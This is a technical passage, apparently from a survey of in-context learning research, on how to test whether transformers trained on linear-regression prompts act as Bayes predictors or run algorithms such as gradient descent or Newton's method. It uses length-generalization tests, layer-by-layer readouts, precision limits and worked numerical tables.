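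A test could use Panwar and colleagues' two families of tasks, in which the first of ten weights is always 3 or −3 and the rest are Gaussian. The model would train on a long but finite list of tasks from this distribution, with some noise in the labels. Without noise, no training task would exactly fit a prompt from a new task, so the finite-task predictor would be undefined. With a noise variance of 0.25, the candidate predictors still give different estimates of the first weight on the earlier prompt for these families, which has a single example with a label of 3. The Bayes predictor for the distribution the list was drawn from estimates 2.25, least squares estimates 0.3, and the best predictor that is linear in the label estimates about 1.5.

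The one-example prompt cannot show whether the network has generalized beyond its training tasks. With 32,768 training tasks, thousands would still be plausible after one example, so the finite-task predictor would also answer about 2.25. The tester therefore also needs longer prompts from new tasks, where the finite-task predictor should do clearly worse than the Bayes predictor for the underlying distribution.

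If a network does well on the long prompts, an answer of about 2.25 on the short one would support the smoother prior, while an answer of 0.3 or 1.5 would point to a general procedure. Repeating the test at several stages of training also matters, since a network could show one behaviour early in training and another later. Other tests examine the choice of prior by sampling whole continuations from networks trained on finite lists of tasks, instead of reading off one prediction.

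## Prompts shorter or longer than those seen in training

The longer the prompt, the less the prior should matter. In the earlier one-dimensional example with inputs of ±1 and λ = 1, the Bayes predictor multiplies the least-squares estimate by n/(n + 1), so the prior counts as much as one extra example with a label of zero. Its weight is 1/5 with four examples, 1/9 with eight and 1/41 with 40.

A method tuned to one prompt length keeps the same balance between prior and data at other lengths. The averaged gradient step tuned on four examples multiplies the least-squares estimate by 0.8 at every length. Its expected squared error for w is 0.04 + 0.64/n, where the 0.04 comes from the missing fifth of the weight and does not shrink as examples are added. The Bayes predictor's error is 1/(n + 1). With 40 examples, the gradient step's error is 0.056 and the Bayes predictor's is 0.024. An error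 that levels off as prompts grow is therefore a sign of a fixed balance.

Shorter prompts can separate the two methods even better. With a single example, the Bayes predictor keeps 0.5 and the tuned step still keeps 0.8. For a query of ±1, the average squared gap between their predictions is then 0.18, compared with 0.04 with unlimited examples.

### A posterior that discounts long prompts

A network could compute the Bayes predictor at its training length and still not let the prior fade at other lengths. This would happen if its answer depended on the average over the examples but not on how many there were. Let n_train be the context length in training and n_test the length at test time. The log-likelihood of a task given a training prompt is n_train times the average log-likelihood per example. If the network keeps the factor n_train when the prompt has n_test examples, it uses

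n_train × (average log-likelihood) = (n_train/n_test) × (total log-likelihood).

This is the same as raising the likelihood to the power α = n_train/n_test before multiplying it by the prior. Statisticians call the result a power posterior or fractional posterior. The examples count for less than they should when the prompt is longer than those in training (α < 1), and for more than they should when it is shorter (α > 1).

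With Gaussian noise, raising the likelihood to the power α is equivalent to dividing the noise variance by α. The power posterior is therefore ridge regression with penalty λ/α, and its shrinkage factor is

s/(s + λ/α).

If a model was trained on prompts with four examples, a prompt with eight has α = 0.5 and a penalty of 2, so the factor is 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8. The averaged gradient step also gives 0.8. When the inputs are ±1, the two agree at every length, so changing the length alone cannot separate them.

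The power posterior and the averaged step respond differently to the size of the inputs. If the average squared input in the eight-example prompt is 0.5 instead of 1, the sum of squared inputs, s, falls from 8 to 4. The power posterior then keeps 4/(4 + 2) = 0.67, and the averaged step keeps 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

| Prompt | s | Bayes predictor | Power posterior | One step, averaged loss | One step, summed loss |
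|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 examples, average squared input 1 (training) | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 examples, average squared input 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 8 examples, average squared input 1 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 8 examples, average squared input 0.5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

A tester needs both eight-example prompts, because the Bayes predictor and the summed step agree on the one with smaller inputs. If every training input is ±1, training also never produces the prompt with smaller inputs, which is the problem described earlier. Gaussian training inputs avoid this, since about one in seven prompts with eight standard Gaussian inputs has an average squared input below 0.5. The tester then has to use the step size given earlier for Gaussian inputs, 0.57.

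The results of such a test are easy to report as the ridge penalty that best reproduces the network's answers at each prompt length. The penalty stays at 1 for the Bayes predictor, but for the power posterior it is proportional to the length, at 0.5 with two examples, 2 with eight and 8 with 32.

The power posterior also behaves differently from the Bayes predictor when the prior is a finite list of tasks. In the earlier example, where the list was w = 1 and w = −1 and every label was 0.2, the Bayes predictor's estimate reached 0.96 after ten examples. A power posterior trained on four examples gives 0.66 at every length, because its evidence never exceeds four examples' worth. Its error on tasks outside the list therefore does not grow with context length the way the Bayesian explanation predicts.

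### One-layer linear attention at other lengths

The single-layer model of Wu and colleagues is a method tuned to one length, and its error can be calculated at any other. Let H be the covariance of the inputs and N the context length in training. The best weights for the layer give the estimate

ŵ = Γ Xᵀy/n, with Γ = (((tr H + λ)/N) I + ((N + 1)/N) H)⁻¹,

where n is the length of the test prompt and tr H is the total variance of the inputs. The division by n adjusts to the new prompt, but Γ still contains N.

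The model nearly matches ridge regression when the test length M is close to the training length N. At other lengths, a calculation that assumes the noise is at least comparable in size to the signal gives an additional error that grows with the square of λ/M − λ/N.

The size of the penalty depends on how the inputs vary. Suppose M is smaller than N by at least a constant factor, and the variance along the i-th direction is proportional to 1/i². The error of ridge regression shrinks like 1/√M and the model's like √N/M, so for N = 40 and M = 10 the model's rate is worse by a factor of 2. If each direction has half the variance of the one before, the factor is log 40/log 10, or about 1.6. If the variance is spread evenly over fewer than M directions, both methods have the same rate, so a test with only such inputs may show little difference.

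Wu and colleagues also ran a simulation in 20 dimensions with N = 40 and with noise and weights of variance 1. The model's error was close to that of ridge regression when the test prompts had a length near 40, and the gap grew when they were much shorter. They describe no result for prompts much longer than 40.

Their formula does give predictions for longer prompts. With input variances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, as in one of their experiments, the model's expected squared error above the noise is about 0.21 at 40 examples. With unlimited examples, it falls only to about 0.07, while ridge regression's error goes to zero.

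In one dimension, with Gaussian inputs and all variances equal to 1, a model trained on four examples has these expected errors against the noise-free answer:

| Examples at test time | Model trained on 4 | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

With one example, the model does worse than always answering zero, which has an error of 1. These results are strong evidence about a network that can take only one gradient step, but they do not show that a deeper network would also keep a fixed balance.

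A different theoretical result seems to show the opposite problem, too little shrinkage on long prompts. In *In-Context Learning with Representations*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed a one-layer softmax transformer on tasks that combine m fixed functions of the input. The m weights have variance 1, and each function's value has noise of variance τ, so the label noise has an average variance of mτ. They proved that gradient descent trains the network to do ridge regression on the m functions, with a penalty of mτ at every context length N.

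Yang and colleagues compare the network's fixed penalty of mτ with a benchmark whose penalty is Nτ. They conclude that the network acts as if the noise level were (m/N)τ, so it underfits when N is below m and overfits when N is above it. In their experiment, with m = 100 and τ = 0.01, the network's penalty stays at 1, while the benchmark's rises from 0.5 at 50 examples to 1.5 at 150. The network's predictions were closest to the benchmark's when N was near 100.

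Whether this counts as overfitting depends on the benchmark. A penalty of mτ is the average noise variance divided by the weight variance, which is the best penalty for the training distribution at every length. With a penalty that grows in proportion to N, like the power posterior's, the prior's influence never fades. Judged against the Bayes predictor, the trained network has the right penalty. The analysis also uses the same N in training and testing, so it compares networks trained at different lengths and does not test how a frozen network handles a longer prompt.

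### Evidence from deeper transformers

Garg and colleagues report linear-regression results only for prompt lengths covered in training, so their experiment gives little information about unfamiliar lengths. The shifts they describe in their main text change the inputs, weights, noise or query, but not the length.

The most direct evidence for a power posterior comes from *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026), which studies the estimation of many means rather than regression. An unknown distribution generates n rates, and each rate generates one Poisson count, a random whole number whose average is the rate. The network receives the n counts and estimates all n rates. Each count helps it estimate the other rates because the count carries information about the shared distribution.

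Their transformer has no position encodings (signals that mark where each item sits in the input) and no causal mask (the rule that stops a position from attending to later ones). Its estimate for one count therefore depends only on that count and on the proportions of the values in the whole list, so repeating the list leaves every estimate unchanged. They proved that if such a network computes the exact Bayesian estimate for lists of length n, then on longer lists of length n_test it uses a power posterior, which raises the likelihood to the power α = n/n_test. The extra error from not knowing the distribution still shrinks as the training length grows, but the proven bound stops improving once the test lists are much longer than the training lists.

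Cannella and colleagues tested this by training on a prior with only a few candidate distributions, so that they could compute the posterior exactly. For several pairs of training length n and test length n_test, they measured the average squared distance between the transformer's estimates and those of power posteriors with many values of α. The distance was smallest near α = n/n_test for every pair. This is good evidence because the theory fixes α in advance, and the minimum could easily have been elsewhere. In another experiment, a transformer trained on lists of 512 counts continued to improve on longer lists, though the improvement may level off.

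Regression transformers may behave differently. Most have a causal mask, so the network processes the first copy of an example differently from a later copy, and the proof about repeated lists does not apply. Many also train on several lengths at once. The experiment shows that a network can match the Bayes predictor at its training length and follow a power posterior at other lengths. In regression, the same behavior would appear as a ridge penalty of λ × n_test/n_train.

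### Position encodings

The network may also fail at a new length for reasons unrelated to either explanation. GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each position in the prompt. The vectors for positions beyond the longest training prompt are never trained, so a longer prompt gives the network inputs it has not learned to use.

In Panwar and colleagues' first regression experiments, accuracy got worse on prompts longer than those in training. Removing the position encodings greatly improved accuracy on longer prompts, for both dense and sparse regression, and barely changed it at the training lengths. They left the encodings out of their other experiments by default. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) likewise found, on tasks other than regression, that transformers handled longer sequences better without explicit encodings.

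*Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) separates the effect of unfamiliar positions from that of unfamiliar prompt lengths. Its earlier experiments used prompts of 1 to 100 examples. For this test, it trained some networks only on prompts shorter than 44 examples and others only on prompts longer than 45, then tested them at the lengths left out. The networks generally still worked at those lengths if the positional encodings were removed or handled properly. They performed much better at positions whose encodings had been included in training, even when they had never seen a prompt of that length.

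A tester can therefore start each training prompt at a random position, so that every position used in the test is trained even though no prompt is longer than n_train. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), such random shifts considerably improved performance on longer sequences in tasks that simulate simple machines. The paper also compared two types of position encoding at the training length of 40 and at length 80. The type that did as well or better at 40 could do worse at 80, so accuracy at the training length does not show that the encodings will cause no errors on longer prompts.

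Training without positional encodings is simpler, but it makes it harder for the network to count the examples, and the Bayes predictor depends on that count. Training networks both with and without the encodings shows whether a result depends on them.

### Attention that averages

Softmax attention computes an average, and the linear attention in Wu and colleagues' model divides by the prompt length, so neither output automatically grows with prompt length. A layer that added up contributions without dividing would double its output if the number of examples doubled. A shrinkage factor that stays at 0.8 as the prompt gets longer may therefore result from how the layer normalises its weights, regardless of which algorithm the network has learned.

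Small details of the normalisation can decide whether a network passes a length test. In the example with inputs of ±1, suppose the query position gives equal attention to each of the n examples and to itself, and that its own contribution is zero. The layer then computes Xᵀy/(n + 1), which is exactly the Bayes predictor at every length. If the query does not attend to itself, the layer computes Xᵀy/n, and training on four examples scales this by 0.8. Only the first network would pass the test, although both trained on the same data and take a simple average.

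One control is to train networks that are identical except for the normalisation and see which results still hold. Another is to repeat every example in a training-length prompt. In the example with four inputs, a network whose answer depends only on proportions still gives 0.8, while the Bayes predictor's formula counts the copies as new evidence and gives 0.89. Exact repeats are very unlikely in training with noisy labels, so this test is best used alongside prompts with fresh examples.

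The tester can also hold the number of examples fixed and reduce the information in them. If two of the four inputs are zero, s is 2, so the Bayes predictor keeps 0.67 and either gradient step keeps 0.4. The power posterior agrees with the Bayes predictor here because α is 1. A network that keeps 0.67 on this prompt but 0.8 on a prompt with two ordinary examples is not taking a fixed gradient step. Its normalisation, its position encodings or a power posterior could explain why the two values differ.

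### Training on every prefix or on one length

The interpretation of a length test depends on the prompt lengths used in training. Garg and colleagues train on every prefix, so a prompt with eight examples is ordinary training input for their network. They also use a curriculum that begins with 11 pairs per prompt in five dimensions and adds two pairs and one dimension every 2,000 steps, up to 41 pairs in 20 dimensions. Wu and colleagues fix a single length to simplify their analysis. A result about a model trained at one length does not carry over to a transformer trained on every prefix.

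Training on prefixes can separate the explanations even at prompt lengths seen in training. Suppose the inputs are ±1 and the network trains on prompts with one to four examples, all equally common. The Bayes predictor keeps 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80 of the least-squares slope at these lengths, while the best fixed step on the averaged loss keeps 0.66 at all of them. The average squared gap between the two predictions is 0.05 with one example and 0.025 with four. After training on four-example prompts alone, the gap at that length is zero.

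Such a network also had to adjust the balance between prior and data during training, so it may continue the pattern n/(n + 1) beyond four examples. Success at eight examples would then show that it learned how the prior's weight shrinks as examples are added. The same success after training on one length would be more surprising, and would suggest that the architecture happens to generalize correctly to other lengths.

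A tester can find out which training lengths matter by training two copies of the network on the same prompts, one with the loss at every position and one with the loss only at the final query, and testing both at each length. The tester can also leave out a band of lengths in the middle of the training range, so that the positions beyond the gap still receive training. If a network was trained on only one length, a shorter prompt puts the query at a position where the network never had to predict. Shifting the prompt so that the query falls at its usual position makes it more likely that a poor answer is due to the number of examples.

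## Comparing layers of the network with steps of an algorithm

The tests so far compare only final predictions. An iterative method also produces a partial answer after every step, and a transformer produces new activations after every layer, from which a tester can read out a prediction. If the network runs the method, with some number of steps per layer, these intermediate predictions should match the method's partial answers. To check this, the tester can run both on the same prompts and compare how quickly the network's error falls across layers and the method's error falls across steps.

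Comparing layers with algorithm steps can distinguish procedures that end at the same function. On noiseless prompts, gradient descent and Newton-type iteration both converge to the least-squares solution, which is also the Bayes predictor for Gaussian weights, but they do so at very different speeds.

### How quickly each method should improve

Suppose the inputs have two directions and S = XᵀX has eigenvalues 100 and 1, so its condition number is 100. The shrinkage factors are the fractions of the least-squares weight that each method is still missing after k steps.

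Gradient descent diverges along the first direction if the step size is above 0.02. The best fixed step size for both directions is 2/101, which leaves 98% of the error in the weights after each step. Reducing the error to 1% of its initial value takes about 230 steps, and would take about 2,300 with a condition number of 1,000.

Newton-type iteration squares the missing fraction at every step. Its speed depends on the starting guess for the inverse of S. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of S, and another common choice is a multiple of the identity matrix. The table shows the fraction still missing along the direction with eigenvalue 1:

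| Steps | Gradient descent, best fixed step | Newton, starting from S/10,000 | Newton, starting from I/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.9998 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.923 | 0.998 | 0.851 |
| 8 | 0.852 | 0.975 | 0.076 |
| 12 | 0.787 | 0.664 | about 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 16 | 0.726 | 0.0014 | about 0 |

On a logarithmic scale, gradient descent's error falls in a straight line, while the error of Newton's method barely changes at first and then drops sharply. With the first starting guess, Newton's method has a larger error than gradient descent for the first eleven steps. A comparison that covers only a few early layers could therefore favour the wrong method.

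Prediction error can hide most of this. If queries vary in the same way as the examples, the second direction contributes only about 1% of the variance of y, so a network that ignores it still has a small error. Recovering the network's implied weights after each layer and computing a shrinkage factor for each direction avoids the problem.

Gradient descent with a fixed step is also a weak baseline. In this example, one step of size 1/100 followed by one of size 1 gives the exact answer, and a trained network could learn a different step size for each layer. For eigenvalues anywhere between 1 and 100, twelve well-chosen step sizes leave at most 18% missing, compared with up to 79% for the best fixed step. Conjugate gradient is the fairest baseline, because it is limited to the quantities that k gradient steps can build but uses the combination of them that best fits each prompt's examples.

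Ordinary inputs can produce badly scaled prompts. With 40 standard Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions, the condition number of S is about 34, but with 20 inputs it is typically in the thousands. Testers can therefore change how hard the problem is for gradient descent by changing the context length, without leaving the training distribution.

### Reading predictions out of a twelve-layer transformer

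Fu and colleagues ran the most detailed version of this test. Their main network uses the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and 8 attention heads per layer, and they trained it on noiseless problems in 20 dimensions with up to 40 examples. Such a network normally makes its prediction by applying a linear map, called the readout, to the activations of its last layer only. They froze the rest of the network and trained a new readout for each layer, which gave 12 predictions for every query.

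The predictions improved from layer to layer. With more examples than dimensions, the error fell at an accelerating rate from layer 3 to layer 8, as it does in Newton's method. For each layer, Fu and colleagues found the number of steps of each algorithm that gave the most similar errors. Between layers 3 and 9, the matching number of Newton iterations rose by about three per layer. In the example above, three Newton iterations reduce the missing fraction from 0.66 to 0.04. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers added hundreds.

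The accelerating improvement stopped in the last few layers, whose predictions nearly matched those of least squares. Fu and colleagues suggest that training does little to reduce an error that is already tiny. A 24-layer network showed the same trend.

They repeated the experiment with badly scaled inputs. Half of the directions had variance 100 and half had variance 1. Each prompt used a new random rotation, so no fixed preconditioning matrix could correct the scaling. The transformer's performance still matched about 21 Newton iterations, as it had for ordinary inputs, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge. This is strong evidence against the hypothesis that each layer performs one gradient step of fixed size. But the low-variance directions again contribute only about 1% of the variance of y, so the comparison is informative only at errors well below 1% of that variance.

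Fu and colleagues report in an appendix that conjugate gradient was also slower than the transformer. This result is stronger evidence than the 2,000 steps because it counts against one gradient step per layer with any choice of step sizes.

For contrast, they trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads the prompt one item at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. It had 10 layers and 5.3 million parameters, compared with the transformer's 9.5 million. Its predictions did not improve across layers, and a readout from the first layer did as well as the whole network. Its final error was similar to that of Newton's method after five iterations, but it fitted recent examples better than early ones. Online gradient descent, which takes one step per example in order, has the same bias. The cosine similarity between the errors of each network and those of each algorithm shows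 the difference:

| Network | Newton | Gradient descent | Online gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.806 |
| LSTM | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.954 |

Most of these similarities are high, and the transformer is almost as similar to gradient descent as to Newton's method. The argument that it uses a fast method therefore depends on how the number of algorithm steps that best matches each layer grows with depth.

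### What a retrained readout can add

The network never uses the readouts that Fu and colleagues trained, and training them may have created part of the trail. Suppose a network's first two layers compute only Xᵀy and SXᵀy, the quantities behind two steps of gradient descent. If S has eigenvalues 100 and 1 in every prompt, then

1.01 Xᵀy − 0.01 SXᵀy

is exactly the least-squares solution. A retrained readout would find these coefficients, so the test would show a perfect answer after two layers. Two fixed gradient steps leave 96% of the second weight missing. In the actual experiments S changes from prompt to prompt, so no fixed combination could be exact, but a fitted readout could still make a gradient-based network look faster than it is.

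Two of Fu and colleagues' results limit this objection. Conjugate gradient converged more slowly than the transformer, even though it chooses the best combination separately for each prompt and a readout has to use the same one for all prompts. The LSTM also had retrained readouts but didn't improve across layers, so retraining alone does not produce that improvement. Neither result shows that later layers build on the answers that the readouts extract.

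Akyürek and colleagues froze a network trained on four-dimensional problems and trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to recover Xᵀy and the least-squares weights from its activations. Xᵀy became recoverable at around layer 7 and the weights at around layer 12. Probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones, so the network encodes both quantities nonlinearly and a linear readout can miss information. Probes did much worse on a control network trained on problems where the weights never changed. The earlier appearance of Xᵀy supports an algorithm that computes it first, but gradient descent and closed-form ridge regression both do that.

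Several checks would make the layer comparison more convincing:

- Apply the network's original final readout to the earlier layers, with no retraining.
- Fit readouts of the same kind to the intermediate quantities of gradient descent and Newton's method, so that the algorithms get the same help as the network.
- Change the estimate held in a middle layer and watch what later layers do with the error.

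The last check is the most informative because it tests whether the network uses its intermediate answers. In the example with eigenvalues 100 and 1, suppose the change leaves 10% of the second weight missing. Six gradient steps with a fixed step size would reduce the missing share to about 9%, while a single Newton iteration whose estimate of the inverse had the same error would reduce it to 1%. The check is difficult to run because it requires finding how the network stores its estimate.

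### Newton's method or another fast method

Fu and colleagues conclude only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. They do not claim that it runs Newton's method specifically, because its layers also line up with steps of BFGS, which builds up an approximation of the inverse curvature matrix from successive gradients.

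The known ways of building Newton's method into a transformer need too many layers per iteration to explain the match. Fu and colleagues proved that k iterations fit into k + 8 layers, with three layers to prepare the starting guess and five to produce the prediction. A 12-layer network built this way would complete four iterations, but the trained network reached the equivalent of about 21. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, show that linear attention alone can perform one iteration in two layers with two heads each. These constructions prove that a transformer can run Newton's method, but a trained network that matches three iterations per layer must be computing its predictions some other way.

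The count of three per layer also depends on the starting guess. In the table above, Newton's method needs 16 steps to get below 1% from the first guess and nine from the second. Giannou and colleagues identify this initial waiting period as the main drawback of the standard iteration. They compare transformers with faster variants that raise the error to the power n at every step instead of squaring it, so one step with n = 8 is equivalent to three ordinary iterations. In their experiments, trained transformers seemed to outperform Newton's method in the first layers, and layer normalisation, which rescales activations between operations, significantly affected performance on linear regression.

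One layer need not equal one gradient step. After k steps, gradient descent's estimate contains powers of S up to k − 1, while the estimate from Newton's method contains powers up to 2^(k+1) − 1 if it starts from a multiple of S. After three steps, the highest power is 2 for gradient descent and 15 for Newton's method. A linear-attention layer multiplies three copies of its input together, so it can triple the highest power in the activations. Over several layers, the power can therefore grow exponentially with depth, as it does with the number of steps in Newton's method.

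GD++, the gradient-descent variant that von Oswald and colleagues used to match their deeper networks, replaces every input x, including the query, with x − γSx in each layer. This leaves the correct answer unchanged but turns each eigenvalue s of S into s(1 − γs)². If γ is 1/(3L), where L is the largest eigenvalue, L falls to 4L/9 and the small eigenvalues barely change. With γ reset in each layer, six layers reduce a condition number of 100 to about 1.4, after which two gradient steps leave less than 3% of the solution missing.

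The number of layers then grows with the logarithm of the condition number, as the number of Newton steps does. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that reaches second-order rates by approximating the inverse implicitly. The dispute over whether the network uses gradient descent or a second-order method is therefore partly about names. The layer comparison is good evidence against plain gradient descent, but it has not shown which fast method the network uses.

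### Training a separate network for each depth

A tester can avoid readouts by training networks of different depths and comparing each network's final answer with an algorithm's. The match can be very close at one layer, as it was for von Oswald and colleagues' linear-attention layer. Applying that layer repeatedly also gave a loss curve like that of repeated gradient descent.

Akyürek and colleagues trained ordinary softmax transformers of 1 to 16 layers on noiseless problems in eight dimensions, and compared them with textbook methods on prompts with fewer than eight examples. As described earlier, one-layer networks loosely matched a single gradient step. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. A similar progression appeared when they varied the size of the activation vectors instead of the depth.

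Unfinished iteration explains the ridge-like phase more naturally than Bayesian prediction does. These problems had no noise, so the Bayes predictor is least squares, and ridge-like answers depart from it. As shown earlier, stopping gradient descent after k steps of size η gives nearly the same shrinkage as ridge regression with a penalty of 1/(kη).

The ridge penalty that best fits each depth would be more informative than the name of the closest method. If each layer added a gradient step of the same size, the penalty would be inversely proportional to depth, so it would halve between layers two and four. With Newton's method, starting from α times the identity matrix, the penalty would halve with every iteration, because k iterations give exactly the same weights as 2ᵏ gradient steps of size α.

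These depth phases describe separate networks, so the first layer of a 16-layer network need not behave like a one-layer network. A one-layer network has to produce its answer immediately, but a deep network can use its early layers to prepare quantities that are useless as predictions. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues find that layers match steps of the algorithm only from layer 3 onwards.

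### The precision ceiling

If each extra layer added another step of a converging algorithm, deeper networks would keep getting more accurate until they reached the limits of computer arithmetic. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that they do not. On problems with enough information to determine the weights exactly, the transformers' squared error levelled off at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than that of simple algorithms such as gradient descent.

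The group's follow-up, *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, trained networks of up to 64 layers on problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns. At first, adding layers reduced the error faster than adding gradient steps, as Fu and colleagues' results would suggest. Then the gains shrank, with very little difference between 32 and 64 layers. The deepest networks reached a squared error of about 10⁻⁸, almost a million times that of converged gradient descent. The error levelled off at a lower value than in the first study, which suggests that the limit on accuracy depends on the set-up.

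The follow-up attributes the limit on accuracy partly to multiplication and partly to training. Two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers and apply linear maps with squared errors of about 10⁻⁸, but an eight-layer transformer trained only to multiply pairs of numbers reached just 10⁻⁶. The paper also proves that a single softmax attention head cannot square every input exactly. Architectures built from multiplications can represent gradient descent precisely, but standard training reduced their error only to about 10⁻⁵ because of random variation between training batches. With a training recipe that reduced this variation, networks trained on single gradient steps and applied repeatedly reached an error of about 10⁻¹³.

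The follow-up takes the plateau as evidence that transformers are not learning standard numerical algorithms. That inference holds for an algorithm run with exact arithmetic, but one run with imprecise arithmetic would also level off. If each step halves the remaining error in a weight and adds an arithmetic error of 10⁻⁴, the error settles at 2 × 10⁻⁴, and its square stays at 4 × 10⁻⁸ however many steps follow. The plateau does not favour the Bayesian explanation either, because the Bayes predictor has no error on these problems.

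The ceiling limits what the layer comparison can detect. In the two-direction example, a network running three Newton iterations per layer goes from 66% missing to 4% in one layer and to less than 10⁻¹¹ in the next. A network that cannot get below 10⁻⁴ would show only part of that drop, so it would be hard to tell a method that squares its error from one that cubes it. Gradient descent converges slowly enough that it can be ruled out while errors are still well above 10⁻⁴.

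Layer-by-layer readouts could also help explain why the 12-layer transformer in the follow-up did much worse on larger outputs, as described earlier. When the outputs grew tenfold, its squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸, whereas the error of any method linear in the outputs would grow by a factor of 100. If the early layers distort large numbers but the rest of the procedure is sound, later layers should still converge at their usual rate, but to the wrong answer. If the procedure itself breaks down, the predictions should stop improving from layer to layer. The tester would have to train the readouts on large outputs too, because readouts fitted only to ordinary prompts could themselves fail on large outputs.

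### Simplified networks and language models

*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* also criticises the evidence for these algorithms. Many of the theoretical results concern networks with linear attention, in which every example can attend to every other. Standard transformers use softmax attention, let each position attend only to itself and earlier ones, and include feed-forward blocks and layer normalisation. A proof that some weights make a network run gradient descent also does not show that training finds those weights.

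The criticism applies most strongly to the one-layer gradient-descent results. When von Oswald and colleagues used softmax attention, the trained networks at best approximated gradient descent. The criticism applies less to Fu and colleagues' experiments because they used a standard architecture. However, their proof that transformers can run Newton's method assumes unrestricted attention and replaces softmax with a simpler function.

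Extending the test to language models is harder still. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026) describes a plan to give synthetic regression problems to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and compare its squared error with that of one gradient step and of GD++. The paper's results are for classification, so it leaves the question open for regression.

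A close match between the average errors of a network's layers and those of an algorithm's steps would be weak evidence that the network runs the algorithm, since methods with equal average errors can make different predictions. A better test would compare predictions on each prompt, at several condition numbers and after each layer. It would still not test the Bayesian explanation directly, because the prior behind a language model's training text is unknown.

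### What intermediate layers reveal about the Bayesian explanation

The layer comparison distinguishes one algorithm from another. The plain Bayesian explanation makes no prediction about intermediate layers, so a match with Newton's method is not evidence against it. For example, a network could compute the Bayes predictor for noisy data by running Newton's method on S + λI instead of S.

Noisy problems make the predictions at successive layers more relevant to how a network produces ridge-like answers. If a network runs an algorithm to convergence on the penalised error, its predictions should settle before the last layers, and extra depth should not change its answer. If it instead runs gradient descent on the unpenalised error and stops early, its predictions should still be moving towards least squares at the last layer. A deeper network trained to do this would have to learn smaller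 steps to reach the same answer. Both kinds of network could make nearly the same final predictions.

Panwar and colleagues link the two explanations more closely. They hypothesise that a transformer too small to match the Bayes predictor may still be approximating Bayesian inference, and they draw on work connecting Bayesian inference with gradient-based optimisation. On a strong reading of this hypothesis, gradient descent is the best approximation to the Bayes predictor that a small network can compute. Akyürek and colleagues instead interpret their own small networks as evidence that in-context learning can involve other recognisable computations in place of minimum-risk prediction.

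The strong reading is provably true in one case, a single layer of linear attention. Ahn and colleagues proved that the function with the lowest training loss in this architecture is one step of preconditioned gradient descent. The training loss is the average squared gap to the Bayes predictor plus a constant, so for any architecture, the function with the lowest loss that it can represent is also the one closest to the Bayes predictor on training prompts. The two explanations therefore describe the same function, and no test on a perfectly trained network of this type can separate them.

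For other architectures the claim can fail, because something better than gradient descent may be just as cheap. In the earlier example where the true weight is always 1 or −1 and the noise variance is 1, the Bayes estimate is tanh(Xᵀy). If every prompt has four inputs of ±1, the best single gradient step gives Xᵀy/5:

| Xᵀy | Bayes predictor | Best gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
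| 4 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

One layer of attention can compute Xᵀy, and a feed-forward block after it can turn the result into the Bayes curve. If a one-layer network with such a block follows the curve, it is approximating the Bayes predictor within the limits of its architecture, and gradient descent is just the form that approximation takes for Gaussian weights. If it stays on the gradient step's straight line even though it could learn the curve, the gradient step reflects a bias of the architecture or of training. Training the same network directly on the curve first would confirm that it can learn it.

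This kind of test is meaningful only if the tester specifies the limits on a network's capacity before measuring the network. Otherwise any departure from the Bayes predictor could be attributed to limited capacity. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning* fixes how many numbers the examples can pass on in total. It compares three linear-attention networks with the same total: a deep one that passes one number per layer, a one-layer network with feed-forward blocks, and a one-layer network without them.

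With Gaussian weights, all three networks reached about the same loss, as the theory predicted. With the tree-shaped prior, each one-layer network matched the loss calculated for the best strategy of its kind. The deep network's loss was lower than both, but higher than the loss calculated for layer-by-layer search. These losses are good evidence for a resource-limited version of the Bayesian explanation, because the predictions came from the prior and the limit on communication.

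That version does make predictions about intermediate layers. If each layer decides what to look for next from what earlier layers have found, then replacing those decisions with ones from another prompt should increase the error, particularly when the other prompt's task lies on a distant branch of the tree. The study tested this on an eight-layer network by replacing its attention keys, which determine what it extracts from the examples, with keys recorded from another prompt. Replacing them from an early layer onwards caused a large error when the two tasks diverged near the root of the tree. There was no such effect when the tasks were close together or the replacement began in a late layer.

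The finding that depth gives no advantage with Gaussian weights is compatible with the steady improvement Fu and colleagues found over twelve layers, because the two studies pose different problems. The theory assumes very long prompts with equally scaled, uncorrelated inputs, so XᵀX is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix and inverting it requires little more than rescaling. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, XᵀX differs from prompt to prompt, and extra layers can help by inverting it.

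## Inputs from unseen directions and adversarially chosen examples

The tests so far changed the examples and averaged over ordinary queries. The tester can also choose the query, which helps when two methods differ in only a few directions. Least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent and Newton's method each turn the examples into a weight vector and multiply it by the query x. If two of them produce the vectors ŵ_A and ŵ_B, their predictions differ by

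(ŵ_A − ŵ_B)·x.

Among queries x of the same length, this gap is largest when x points along ŵ_A − ŵ_B and zero when x is perpendicular to it.

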